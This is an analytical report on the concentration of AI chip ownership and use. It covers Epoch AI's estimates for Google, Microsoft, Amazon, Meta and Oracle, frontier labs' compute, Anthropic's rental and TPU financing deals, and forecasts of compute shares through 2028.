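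Google's TPUs make the supply of AI chips less concentrated but their ownership more concentrated. Without TPUs, the world would have had about 16.25 million H100e, Google's share would have been about 8%, and the named owners' contribution to the ownership HHI would have been about 1,000 instead of 1,250. Nvidia's share among vendors would have been higher, at 80%, which alone would have contributed 6,400 points to the vendor HHI. This assumes that Google wouldn't have bought more Nvidia chips instead. If it had, vendor concentration would have been higher still.

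### How firm the ranking is

Google is securely in first place when chips are counted in H100e. Even at the low end of the interval for TPUs, it would have about 4.4 million H100e, nearly a million more than Microsoft's estimated 3.4 million. For Microsoft to match that, its share of Nvidia's 2025 sales would have to have been over 30%, compared with the 21% that Epoch AI assumes, and no analyst estimate is close to 30%.

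Microsoft's second place has looked fairly secure only since March 2026, when Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips because of a single company disclosure. With the earlier count, Amazon would have had about 3.2 million H100e, only 200,000 fewer than Microsoft. The revision widened that gap to 900,000.

Ranking Amazon above Meta is close to a guess. Amazon's estimated lead is 250,000 H100e, and it would shrink by 200,000 if one percentage point of Nvidia's 2025 sales were moved from Amazon to Meta. Amazon's share is unclear by two points in Epoch AI's notes. The estimates also omit Meta's in-house chips and Amazon's Trainium3, and the numbers of older Trainiums and of Meta's AMD chips are uncertain. Oracle is probably ahead of CoreWeave, but the two would be level if Oracle's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales was two points lower than assumed.

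Overlapping intervals are a poor guide to how likely these reversals are, because the uncertainty of the difference between two companies depends on how their errors move together:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Var measures how widely an estimate could vary, and Cov is positive when the two errors tend to go in the same direction. Suppose that the estimates for Microsoft and Meta each have a standard error of 15%, an invented figure. Microsoft's 90% interval would run from about 2.6 million to 4.2 million H100e and Meta's from 1.7 million to 2.8 million. The intervals overlap, but the chance that Meta really owns more than Microsoft depends on the source of the errors:

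| Source of the errors | Chance that Meta owns more |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's total sales, which affect both companies equally | 0% |
| Two unrelated sources | 3% |
| The split between the two, so that one's gain is the other's loss | 9% |

If the only uncertainty is how many chips Nvidia sold, Microsoft's holdings are always 1.5 times Meta's. Even if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, Meta is unlikely to own more chips than Microsoft, because Microsoft would have to be near the bottom of its interval while Meta was near the top of its own.

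Because the companies' estimates use the same Nvidia total, a reversal in their ranking is less likely than the overlap suggests. But errors in the companies' shares make a reversal more likely, especially between companies as close together as Amazon and Meta. Epoch AI chose the shares to fit Nvidia's statements about the whole group, so if Microsoft's true share is higher than assumed, the others' shares probably have to be lower.

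Treating the errors in the estimates for Google and Microsoft as unrelated is a reasonable approximation. Most of the uncertainty about Google comes from the price and mix of TPUs, which have little to do with Nvidia's sales.

### Shares by chip power

The H100e compares chips by peak arithmetic performance, so Google's lead could partly reflect the choice of unit. Another way to add up different chips is by thermal design power (TDP), roughly the most electricity a chip draws continuously. Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically draws about twice the TDP of its chips, because its servers, networking and cooling also use power.

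Converting the holdings into power takes an estimate of TDP per H100e for each family of chips:

- **Nvidia:** about 565 watts. This is the average for 4.3 million Hoppers at 700 watts and 2.54 million Blackwells at 1,200 watts, Epoch AI's counts through October 2025. The calculation applies it to AMD's chips too.
- **Trainium:** about 740 watts. Amazon's Indiana campus uses 57% more IT power per H100e than the Blackwells at Abilene, which have a TDP of 474 watts per H100e.
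- **TPU:** 417 watts for the TPUv7, which has a TDP of 960 watts and counts as 2.3 H100e. Google's older TPUs probably need more, so the table also shows a case in which TPUs use 700 watts per H100e, as much as an H100.

The table leaves out Chinese owners. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e but draws far more than 15% of an H100's power, so measuring by power instead of H100e would greatly increase China's share.

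| Owner | Share by H100e | Share by power, TPUs at 417 W | Share by power, TPUs at 700 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 19% | 17% |
| Amazon | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| Meta | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Oracle | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Five together | 75% | 74% | 76% |

The five companies' combined share barely changes, and Google stays first in both cases. Its lead over Microsoft shrinks to about three percentage points if all its TPUs are as efficient as the TPUv7, which is unrealistic because TPUv7 production had only just begun in late 2025. Amazon gains one or two percentage points because its Trainium chips do less arithmetic per watt.

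The top five companies' share is also high when measured by power, so it is not a result of measuring in H100e. But power isn't a better measure of what a company can do with its chips, because it gives more weight to inefficient ones. A company that replaced old chips with new ones that drew the same power would appear to have gained nothing.

### What peak arithmetic misses

Neither unit measures how much data a chip can hold or how fast it can move that data. According to Epoch AI, H100e figures are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. For other work, one H100e of AMD MI300X chips may be more or less useful than one H100e of Google TPUs or Nvidia B300s, depending on memory, software and the task.

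The difference is greatest in inference, which means running a trained model. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. They also read the KV cache, which stores results from the text so far so that the chips don't have to process it again. The arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for data, so doubling a chip's peak speed without improving its memory may do little for the user.

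AI agents make this worse, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times in one task and send mostly the same text each time. SemiAnalysis describes running agents as "inherently a systems problem". The operator has to send each request to machines that already hold the relevant part of the KV cache, or move the cache between machines quickly. Long conversations can also fill a chip's fast memory, so the operator has to move part of the cache to slower memory or disk. A company with many fast chips but poor connections between them will run agents less well than you would expect from its H100e total.

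*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication. Epoch AI built the index because new chips can improve much more at inference than their arithmetic speed would suggest. Li used the index to find that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

These two growth rates give a rough idea of how much the H100e undervalues newer chips. Set both the compute and the inference capacity at the start of the year to 1. If the figures describe the total stock and nobody retired any chips, new chips added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of inference capacity:

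$$\frac{4.6 - 1}{2.6 - 1} = 2.25$$

An H100e bought during the year therefore provided about 2.25 times as much capacity for agents as one that was already installed. Suppose two companies each own a million H100e, but one bought 80% of them in the past year and the other bought 50%. The first would have about 23% more inference capacity, although an ownership table would show them as equal.

This could change the ranking of companies with similar totals, but Li's growth figures cover the whole world, not individual owners. A newer company doesn't necessarily have newer chips than its rivals. CoreWeave installed about 68% of its running compute in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled that year, so about two-thirds of the world's compute was also installed that year. For the largest owners, differences between chip designs probably matter more than age, especially for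 Google, whose TPUs have their own memory and networking.

### Whether the share is still rising

Epoch AI's latest published figure for the top-five share is 71%, at the end of 2025. It left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not yet final, and it still gives 71% as the latest figure in a summary of its main findings that also covers datasets released in September 2026. Evidence about 2026 therefore has to come from the vendors.

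Nvidia's accounts suggest that the share of its chips going to the hyperscalers has fallen, but the original and restated figures differ on when the fall began. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew 22% from the previous quarter, and the company said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth. Its restated figures, however, put the Hyperscale share that quarter well above its April 2025 level. The share fell the following quarter, by 4 percentage points in the original figures and 11 in the restated ones, and the restated share had not recovered by October 2026.

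Nvidia supplies about two-thirds of new compute, so a ten-point fall in the five companies' share of its sales lowers their share of all new compute by six or seven points. Their share of the total stock of compute changes less, so the 2026 figures are unlikely to show a large change in either direction. If the world total doubled to 40 million H100e by September 2026 and the five took 65% of the additions, their share of the stock would be 68%, down from 71%. If they took 75%, it would be 73%.

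Google's growing TPU purchases would push the share up, since Broadcom's TPU shipments have been growing faster than the market, but Google no longer receives all of those shipments. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs, and it interprets comments by Broadcom's chief executive as a target of 1 GW for 2026. That is enough for roughly 600,000 TPUv7s, or 1.4 million H100e. If deliveries go to plan, Anthropic will own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026 and more compute than Oracle had at the end of 2025.

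SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is another new large owner besides Anthropic. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) counts it as a sixth listed hyperscaler. Together the six were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, three times the rate at the start of 2025. Klein also expects Anthropic and OpenAI to buy much more equipment directly. Anthropic told investors that it already buys equipment directly for some of its compute, partly to reduce its dependence on cloud companies.

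By mid-June 2026, SpaceX's two Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100e, assuming Colossus 1 was unchanged and Colossus 2 had grown fourfold since the end of 2025. Oracle has grown too, with about a million H100e at Abilene alone by late 2026. The five largest owners may therefore have changed. Replacing Oracle with SpaceX or Anthropic would hardly change the top-five share, because the fifth-largest owner contributes only about five percentage points.

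## Who uses the chips

The five AI developers with the most compute used about 38% of the world's installed AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five largest owners held 71% of all the compute sold by then. Google and Meta are in both groups because they also run frontier AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use.

The figures for users come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which covers the five developers that probably had the most compute: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI counts the chips available to each developer for research, training and inference, including those that are sometimes idle. It has not yet added the leading Chinese labs.

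### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In converting the last figure into chips, Epoch AI assigns a 10% probability that it includes cooling and other building loads, in which case the IT power could be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. Epoch AI considers this unlikely because technology companies usually quote IT power, and because the lower IT power could put OpenAI's total at just over 1 million H100e, which seems too low. It also allows for rounding and for mistakes in OpenAI's own count. Its median estimate after these adjustments is 1.95 GW.

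OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes, as it did for CoreWeave, that each year's new megawatts contain the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. It allows for a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters. A longer lag means more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells in the 2025 additions, and so less compute per megawatt. The median works out to about 890 H100e per megawatt:

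$$1{,}950 \text{ MW} \times 892 \text{ H100e per MW} \approx 1.74 \text{ million H100e}$$

The 90% interval is 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

Epoch AI checked this against press reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $25.2 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median from this method, 1.64 million H100e, then corresponds to a price of about $1.75 per H100e-hour:

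$$\frac{\$25.2 \text{ billion}}{8{,}760 \text{ hours} \times \$1.75} \approx 1.64 \text{ million H100e}$$

The two methods use different inputs, so their agreement is better evidence than most checks available for owners. But the match is partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions.

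### The five developers compared

| Developer | H100e used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an assumed split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an assumed split |
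| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two sites near Memphis |
| Total | 6.13 million | | |

The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a rival, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of this power and that they provide roughly 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with almost 980 for Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs.

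Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. If its compute were also 42% of OpenAI's, Anthropic would have only 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But Anthropic probably used 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi alone, and it also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs. Its spending was therefore probably low because Trainiums and TPUs are cheap, or because much of its capacity arrived late in the year.

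SpaceXAI's chip use is the easiest to estimate. The company's two Memphis sites had 554,000 H100e, and it probably had between 30,000 and 120,000 more at smaller sites and cloud companies.

### How Google and Meta divide their chips

The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have the widest uncertainty intervals relative to their size. Epoch AI can estimate fairly well how many chips the labs' parent companies own, but neither company publishes the share its lab uses.

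Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100 chips running at the end of 2025. Google's finance chief said around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, though it is unclear whether she meant half of the power, the money or the computing capacity. The rest serves Google's own research and products, including search and advertising.

DeepMind's work takes up part of each half. The Cloud half includes business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's family of AI models, as well as chips that Google rents to other companies. Epoch AI thinks business use of Gemini took less than 1 million H100e, because Google trailed Anthropic in sales to businesses and all of Anthropic's inference probably took less than that. It assigns DeepMind about 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

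$$3.42 \text{ million} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.57 \text{ million H100e}$$

Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the second from 40% to 80%.

Other evidence suggests that DeepMind's share is large but doesn't show how large. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 in a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. That is almost 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training and research, which fits poorly with the finance chief's statement. Research wouldn't count as Cloud, so it would take up four-fifths of the half that Google uses internally, leaving only a tenth of Google's total compute for search, advertising, YouTube and consumer use of Gemini.

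Meta Superintelligence Labs shares Meta's chips mainly with the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. These systems are also large AI models, and Meta credits them with much of the growth in the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram. Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half of them to the lab, plus about 90,000 that Meta may have rented. Epoch AI calls its range for the lab's share, 33% to 80%, "pretty rough". It bases its median, near half, partly on off-hand remarks by analysts on a podcast and on SemiAnalysis's model of Meta's 2025 purchases.

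Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capex would go to its "core business" rather than generative AI. Recommendation systems may still have received a minority of the chips, because core business capex also includes spending unrelated to AI. For example, if 70% of capex went to AI and 51% to the core business, the core business's share would include the 30% unrelated to AI. That would leave 21% of capex for recommendation systems, or 30% of the AI spending.

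The estimates are too uncertain to establish that OpenAI used more compute than DeepMind. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, there is roughly a 40% chance that DeepMind used more.

### The 38% and the 71%

The five developers' 6.13 million H100e are 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were installed at the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers' 71% is a share of the 20 million that vendors had sold, including chips still in transit or waiting for a building. The developers' total is 31% of that larger number, but this compares running chips with a total that includes uninstalled ones. If uninstalled chips are spread fairly evenly among owners, the hyperscalers also own about 71% of installed compute, so the different totals don't explain the gap between owners and users.

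The two shares can't be added because most of the 38% is also part of the 71%. DeepMind and Meta's lab mostly use their parent companies' chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent mainly from hyperscalers.

The 38% estimate could be off by several points in either direction. If the errors for the five developers are unrelated, their combined use was probably between 5.1 million and 7.4 million H100e, or 32% to 46% of installed compute. Assuming that chips take two quarters to deploy instead of one would lower the estimate of the world's installed compute to about 12 million H100e and raise the five developers' share to nearly half. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You concludes that the five probably used less than half of installed compute.

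Some of the remaining compute goes to Google's and Meta's other work. Josh You thinks some also goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and AI systems for images, video, biology and robotics. Nobody has published a full breakdown.

### Models that run on another company's cloud

Customers can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models from Anthropic or from a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock. Either Anthropic or Amazon could count as the user of the chips that run Claude on Bedrock, because Anthropic's models attract the customers but Amazon runs the machines.

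Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) attribute a rise in Amazon's cloud profit margin in early 2026 mainly to customers' spending on Claude through Bedrock.

Epoch AI follows each developer's accounting, so it treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differently when they are sold through cloud companies. Anthropic pays for the compute, books all the revenue and gives the cloud company a share, so Epoch AI includes the chips used in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud and didn't pay for the compute, so Epoch AI tries to leave those chips out of OpenAI's total. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

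For Anthropic, these chips made up roughly 10% of compute in 2025. Epoch AI inferred this from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners, which suggests about $1 billion of sales through their services. For OpenAI, including Microsoft's chips could add up to about 25%. Treating the two developers alike would widen OpenAI's lead:

| Chips that run models on other companies' clouds | OpenAI | Anthropic | Share of installed compute, all five |
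|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's treatment | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 38% |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 38% |
| Included for both | up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | up to 41% |

It makes more sense to exclude these chips when assessing how fast a developer can improve its models, because the developer can't freely reassign them, but to include them when assessing whose products drive demand for chips. The choice made little difference to the combined share in 2025, but it may matter more now. OpenAI estimated that its own accounting rules would have lowered Anthropic's $30 billion annualised revenue in early 2026 by $8 billion.

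### Anthropic's rented compute in 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100e, equal to nearly a quarter of the capacity it was using at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI lost the use of those chips, but SpaceX still owned them, so a table of chip owners wouldn't show the change.

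Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, according to the passage of SpaceX's S-1 that Willison (2026) quotes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total, but either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so SpaceXAI could get the chips back within months.

Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026.

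Anthropic's accounts show that its compute spending has grown quickly. Forlini reports that it spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the company also has over $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for infrastructure, and expects about half of this to fall due before the end of 2030.

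Spending has probably grown faster than the compute it pays for. If Google's 110,000 GPUs are Blackwells, it is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than twice the $1.75 implied for OpenAI at the end of 2025. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found from Anthropic's amended filing that $5.0 billion of the third quarter's spending went on short-term compute, which costs more than long-term capacity. That is about half of the quarter's bill. Converting the bill into chips at 2025 prices would therefore overstate Anthropic's compute, perhaps by a lot.

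### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of installed compute at the end of 2025. In the May 2026 article, You argues that they could take up most of the remaining capacity within a few years. As a deliberately simple illustration, he starts from a share of 20% and assumes that the two companies' compute quadruples every year while the world's triples:

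$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% after five. The date is very sensitive to the growth rates. Starting from the dataset's 18%, the two developers would reach half of the world's compute at these times:

| The two developers' growth | World growth | Half of world compute |
|---|---|---|
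| 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | mid-2029 |
| 4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | early 2028 |
| 3-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | mid-2031 |

You's figure of fourfold growth is based on OpenAI's compute, which roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. He also cites OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025, and outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Tripling the budget gives fourfold growth in compute only if a dollar buys more compute each year, but GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May. Threefold growth may be a little high for the world as a whole, because he separately found that new compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

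The formula must fail at some point, since a share can't exceed 100%. You expects the two companies' growth to slow towards the world's rate once they have used up the spare capacity. Sustaining fourfold growth after that would mean more than doubling the world's AI capex every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He also points out that long-term contracts already tie up much of the existing capacity.

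In August 2026, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel predicted in Dwarkesh's interview *Dylan Patel* that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable computing capacity by the end of 2028. He expects the world to add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. He estimates that the two companies will take about 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027.

The next table starts from the 3.3 GW that the two companies had at the end of 2025 and a world total of about 18 GW, which is 16 million H100e converted at OpenAI's ratio of compute to power.

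| Year | World adds | The two add | Their total | Share of world power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | 3.3 GW | 18% |
| 2026 | 30 GW | 9 GW (30%) | 12.3 GW | 26% |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 22.5 GW (45%) | 34.8 GW | 36% |
| 2028, if they take half | 70 GW | 35 GW | 69.8 GW | 42% |
| 2028, if they take 70% | 70 GW | 49 GW | 83.8 GW | 50% |

The two companies would need about 70% of the power capacity added in 2028 to reach half of the total. But Patel's forecast is about computing capacity, and newer chips do much more work per watt. If each year's chips did 50% more work per watt than the previous year's, the companies would need about 60% of the 2028 additions. His forecast therefore depends on the two companies taking well over half of new capacity in 2028, which goes beyond the deals he describes for 2027.

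Patel thinks they can do this by outbidding everyone else. He puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and says Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). But Patel expects prices to rise as the two companies buy more. He thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of the new supply, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much. He also says regulation could stop the two companies from releasing their best models, which would lower their revenue per megawatt and weaken their bids.

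Anthropic's results since the interview suggest that its advantage over other bidders isn't growing steadily. Its compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter (Forlini) to 58% in the third (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). These costs include research and training, so they don't contradict Patel's claim that selling access to models is very profitable. But the increase left Anthropic with less of each dollar of revenue to bid for more chips.

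## Leased, jointly owned and uninstalled chips

Like Anthropic, the five hyperscalers need more compute than they can pay for out of income. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that their combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It should exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their operating cash flow for the first time. To cover the rest, companies lease equipment, form joint ventures with investors, and borrow through special-purpose vehicles, which are companies created for a single deal. As a result, the company that uses a chip often doesn't own it, and sometimes no technology company does.

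Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes ownership "informally" to whoever seems to control the chips. It counts rented chips as the cloud company's and jointly owned chips as the technology company's. Chips that a company has pledged as collateral still count as its own, although lenders can seize them if it fails to repay its debt.

### Shared sites and rented chips

One company can control a chip while another bears the financial risk of owning it. The table applies Epoch AI's rules to four cases. Its entries on control and losses follow from each company's role, but contract guarantees could shift some of the losses.

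| Case | Who decides what runs | Who loses if the user stops paying | Counted as owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI, while it rents the chips | Oracle on the chips, and the site's owners if Oracle then stops paying rent | Oracle |
| Colossus 2 | xAI, or Anthropic for the part it rents | xAI and outside investors | xAI |
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta and outside investors | Meta, once it has chips there |
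| Neocloud chips rented by Microsoft | Microsoft and its customers | Microsoft during its contract, the neocloud afterwards | The neocloud |

At Abilene, the data-centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least part of the site, but Oracle reportedly buys all the chips. Epoch AI knows of no stake held by OpenAI or by the Stargate joint venture, which was announced in January 2025 and seemed largely defunct by early 2026. Counting the chips as Oracle's makes sense because Oracle would keep them if OpenAI left. But while OpenAI stays, Oracle's total includes compute that Oracle can't freely use.

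Oracle has also left some of the construction risk with the owners of its sites. It told investors that it doesn't start paying for a lease until it receives the completed data centre. If a building is late, the owner collects no rent, but Oracle may still have paid for chips that it can't install.

Epoch AI counts all of Colossus 2 as xAI's "for simplicity", although outside investors own part of it. This has little effect on the estimated worldwide distribution of compute. If the investors owned half of the 278,000 H100e there at the end of 2025, subtracting their half would lower xAI's share of the world's compute from 2.8% to 2.1%. The lower figure would also be a worse measure of how much compute xAI controls, because the investors don't run the chips.

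Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX at both Colossus sites, and either side can end the rental at short notice. This gives SpaceX more control over the chips than a cloud company has when its customer holds a contract for several years. Epoch AI applies the same rule to both kinds of rental.

Hyperion, a data centre that Meta will own jointly with outside investors, was still under development in April 2026, so it added nothing to Meta's total for 2025. If the investors pay only for the buildings, Meta will own the chips outright, as Oracle does at Abilene. If the joint venture also buys chips, they would still count as Meta's under Epoch AI's approach, but the purchase might not appear in Meta's capex. Capex becomes a less reliable guide to Meta's Nvidia purchases as more of the spending moves into joint ventures.

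Hyperscalers also rent chips. Microsoft rents from neoclouds, and Meta has signed deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Deals between two of the five hyperscalers don't change the top-five share, but chips rented from a neocloud aren't included in it. If the five rented every chip CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025 and those chips counted as theirs, the top-five share would be 75% instead of 71%. The actual increase must be smaller, because CoreWeave also rents to OpenAI and others. Counting rentals from smaller neoclouds could also raise the share.

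### Anthropic's TPUs

Anthropic's $21 billion of TPU orders, placed in late 2025 and early 2026, ended Epoch AI's simple rule that every TPU belongs to Google.

Broadcom's apparent target of 1 GW for 2026 implies about 600,000 TPUv7 chips. If Anthropic's $21 billion in orders cover the same chips, Anthropic is paying about $35,000 for each one. That is well above the $10,000 to $14,300 that Google pays Broadcom, probably because it includes complete racks and a profit for Google. Dividing the $21 billion by Google's price would give 1.5 million to 2.1 million chips, which is too many.

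Anthropic may not become the legal owner of most of these chips either. Latham (2026), the law firm that represented the investment company Apollo, announced a $35 billion financing for Anthropic's "previously announced capacity expansion" of more than 1 GW. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a special-purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows $34.5 billion from investors, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.

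The deal and the earlier orders probably cover many of the same chips. If so, Epoch AI's April forecast that Anthropic would own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026 was wrong about legal ownership, though Anthropic may still control that share.

Broadcom, Anthropic and the investors share the risk. Senior lenders provide $30 billion and have first claim on the money from selling the racks if Anthropic defaults. Junior lenders provide the other $4.5 billion and are paid only after the senior lenders. Broadcom guarantees the senior debt up to a maximum of $29 billion, according to its June quarterly report, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. The vehicle reportedly has about $800 million of equity, which would absorb losses before any lender did.

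Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and Broadcom had the racks sold:

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $0 | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The vehicle will probably never owe the full amount, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive and Anthropic's payments reduce the debt over time. Still, Broadcom, which sells the chips' design and production, has far more to lose on them than most chip vendors have after a sale. The junior lenders charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the senior debt, because they have no guarantee from Broadcom and are repaid last.

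Different companies own the buildings and the chips. Project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the data centres and supply their capacity to Anthropic, while Google guarantees part of the rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying. Broadcom has a similar right to take over Anthropic's lease on the chips. After a default, Google could therefore control a building and Broadcom the TPUs inside it, even though neither company owns them.

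Company accounts may not reveal these arrangements. According to Cape Fear Advisors, US accounting rules require a company to put such a vehicle on its own balance sheet only if the company both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and shares in its losses or gains. A company that only leases the chips records its right to use them as an asset, but not the vehicle's debt. In its June report on the guarantee, Broadcom calls Anthropic only "a customer". Researchers could find the sale, the guarantee and the lease in three different companies' accounts and still not learn how many chips Anthropic has.

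Under Epoch AI's rule for rented compute, the chips would count for AI XPV Platform, which rents them out. But AI XPV Platform has no cloud business and doesn't choose what runs on the chips, so assigning them to Anthropic would fit the dataset's purpose better. 1 GW of TPUv7s provides about 1.4 million H100e, so counting them as Google's rather than Anthropic's would raise the top-five share in late 2026 by about three percentage points.

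### TPU deliveries and other outside buyers

Outside deliveries began in the first half of 2026, though the companies have disclosed more about timing than numbers. In March, Broadcom's chief executive said it was "off to a very good start" on Anthropic's 1 GW. Epoch AI concluded that some chips may have arrived in January, but that the first quarter of deliveries probably totalled no more than 250 MW, or about 150,000 TPUs. Alphabet's finance chief said Google started delivering TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Alphabet expects to record most of the revenue in 2027.

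AI XPV Platform's racks had started to arrive by August. Its lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion by summer 2027. Much of the capacity it is financing will therefore probably arrive in 2027, so counting the whole gigawatt at the end of 2026 could substantially overstate Anthropic's compute.

Anthropic is unlikely to remain the only outside holder of TPUs. IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google also sells TPUs through a cloud joint venture with Blackstone. A Morgan Stanley analyst estimated that Google's TPU sales, excluding cloud rentals, could reach $84 billion in 2027. Broadcom and its partners want AI XPV Platform to finance over 20 GW by the end of 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. However, OpenAI might use the financing for the chip it designed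 with Broadcom instead of for TPUs.

Anthropic's commitments have also grown well beyond the original orders. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports a $125.2 billion commitment to lease TPU capacity for five years. Broadcom would finance about a third of this with a loan convertible into Anthropic shares. If Anthropic missed certain payments, much of what it owed on the lease could fall due at once, and it might be unable to use the loan to pay. A company that leases chips on these terms could lose control of them if its business does poorly.

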